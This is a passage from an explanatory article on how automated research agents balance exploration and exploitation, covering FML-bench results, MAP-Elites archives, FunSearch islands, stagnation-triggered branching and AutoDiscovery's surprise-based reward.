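| The AI Scientist, second version (tree search) | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| OpenEvolve (evolution) | 0.239 | 0.062 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that greedy search suits tasks where improvements are common, and broader search suits tasks where they are rare. That is plausible, but nearly all of the tree search's lead over Autoresearch on the sparse half comes from two tasks, one on recognising digits with misleading colours and one on training an image network without labels. Zou and colleagues also sorted the tasks by the gains these same agents made, using a measure that leaves out steps that failed to improve on the baseline. The measure therefore captures the size of improvements better than how common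 they were.

These results are all correlations on tasks with a clear metric and a limit of 100 steps. An advance with a 1 in 500 chance per trial would turn up in only 18% of runs of that length, and three such advances would turn up in the same run about 0.1% of the time. FML-bench can therefore show which agents make good use of a short budget, but it can hardly test whether a long, unpromising search would eventually have succeeded.

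### A reserved share for exploration

The simplest way to protect novelty within a fixed budget is to reserve part of it for trials that don't build on the best candidates. In the version of OpenEvolve used on FML-bench, 20% of parents are chosen at random from a population, 70% come from a list of the best programs, and 10% are chosen by random draws that favour higher scores.

The right share of the budget to spend on exploration depends on how rare good ideas are. In a budget of 800 trials, a 20% share is 160 trials, which gives a 27% chance of finding an idea that turns up once in 500 exploratory trials. A 50% share raises that chance to 55% but leaves 400 trials for development instead of 640.

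An exploratory trial can also be wasted if the search immediately judges its result by score. A new idea with poor first results will rarely be chosen as a parent again, so the reserve should also cover some follow-up trials. Station's commitment rule provided this follow-up for whole projects by keeping agents on one direction for at least 60 ticks.

ARTS reserves the language model's first few calls for studying the data, the starting code and the scoring script, and the model cannot run experiments during those calls. Later, the model proposes several hypotheses with a probability for each, and a separate program draws one at random. Juneja and colleagues found that a model choosing from its own list tends to take the first item, and that a model asked for a single idea usually suggests a small tweak.

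### Archives of different solutions

An archive protects unusual candidates by limiting which others they compete with. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides possible solutions into a grid by chosen features and keeps the best candidate in each cell. OpenEvolve's grid has five levels of program length and five levels of difference from other programs, so each population has 25 cells. Suppose the best program so far is long and scores 0.90. A short program that scores 0.40 would lose a direct comparison, but it survives if its cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program, and later trials can build on it.

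Program length is easy to measure but may have little to do with the method a program uses. If two very different algorithms have similar lengths and land in the same cell, the archive discards one of them. The maze experiments suggest that the choice of what to measure matters more than the number of cells, since even 16 sensible squares preserved the route to the goal.

On FML-bench, OpenEvolve produced the most varied solutions but stayed closest to the starting code. Its archive apparently filled with small variations. It ranked fourth of six overall, despite doing well on the sparse half.

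FunSearch keeps several populations, called islands, which evolve separately. From time to time, it empties the worse half of them and restarts each from one of the best programs on the surviving islands. The complete system found the full admissible set in two of five runs, and a version with a single island found it in none of five. This is weak evidence that multiple islands help, because if the two versions were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from the complete system 22% of the time.

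### Broadening the search when progress stalls

A stagnation signal can trigger a change of strategy instead of ending the search. Zou and colleagues' agent, AdaptiveSearch, starts out greedy, like autoresearch. If its best score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, it creates up to three branches from its best earlier programs and develops them in turn. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others, so changing a setting such as the learning rate isn't enough.

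AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208 across all tasks, the highest score of any agent. It came second on the dense half with 0.345 and first on the sparse half with 0.071. The margins are small, and the agent used information it would not have on a new problem. To judge whether a branch had moved far enough from the starting code, it used the greatest distance any agent had reached on the same task in the main experiment.

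The 50-step window limits how much the switch can achieve, because the search can't switch until it has used half its budget. A shorter window would leave more steps for the branches, but it would also interrupt greedy searches that were only between improvements. Switching too early still does less harm than stopping too early, since the branches start from the best programs found so far.

### Rewarding surprise

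AutoDiscovery, the system that Agarwal and colleagues built to choose its own hypotheses, rewards surprise instead of progress towards a goal. Before an experiment, it asks the language model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. It asks 30 more times after showing the model the result. If k₁ answers are "true" before the experiment and k₂ are "true" afterwards, the model's average belief changes from

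(1 + k₁) / 32 to (1 + k₁ + k₂) / 62.

The result counts as surprising if the belief crosses 0.5. Suppose 24 of the first 30 answers are "true", for a belief of 0.78. If only three answers are "true" afterwards, the belief falls to 0.45 and the result is surprising. If nine are, the belief falls only to 0.55 and the result gets no reward.

AutoDiscovery beat other search methods by 5% to 29% in an experiment with GPT-4o. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the experiment with o4-mini, a reasoning model, AutoDiscovery did no better than a greedy tree search. They suspect that the newer model repeats itself less, which would leave less for the search method to correct. Protecting exploration may therefore matter less as models improve, at least in searches of 500 trials.

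Agarwal and colleagues also checked the results with people who had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field. Three people rated each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. They were surprised by 67% of the hypotheses from AutoDiscovery, but by 11% when the search rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising when asked directly. The figure was 15% when the search rewarded hypotheses the model called interesting, and 21% when it rewarded those the model called useful.

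Raters did not consider the surprising findings more interesting or useful. Whichever reward the search used, average ratings were between 0.73 and 0.76 for interest and between 0.78 and 0.80 for usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. It could also mean that the surprising findings were no more valuable than the others.

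A faulty experiment can also produce a surprising result, so this reward may favour errors. Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98% valid and correctly implemented. That share could be lower among the surprising results, which are the ones people would act on.

In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced progressive widening, the rule that had limited how many branches each hypothesis could have. The old rule had produced wide, shallow search trees with relatively simple hypotheses. The new rule compares a hypothesis with its follow-ups and moves deeper whenever one of them looks more promising. The system first tests eight hypotheses directly from the starting point so that it doesn't commit to one branch too early.
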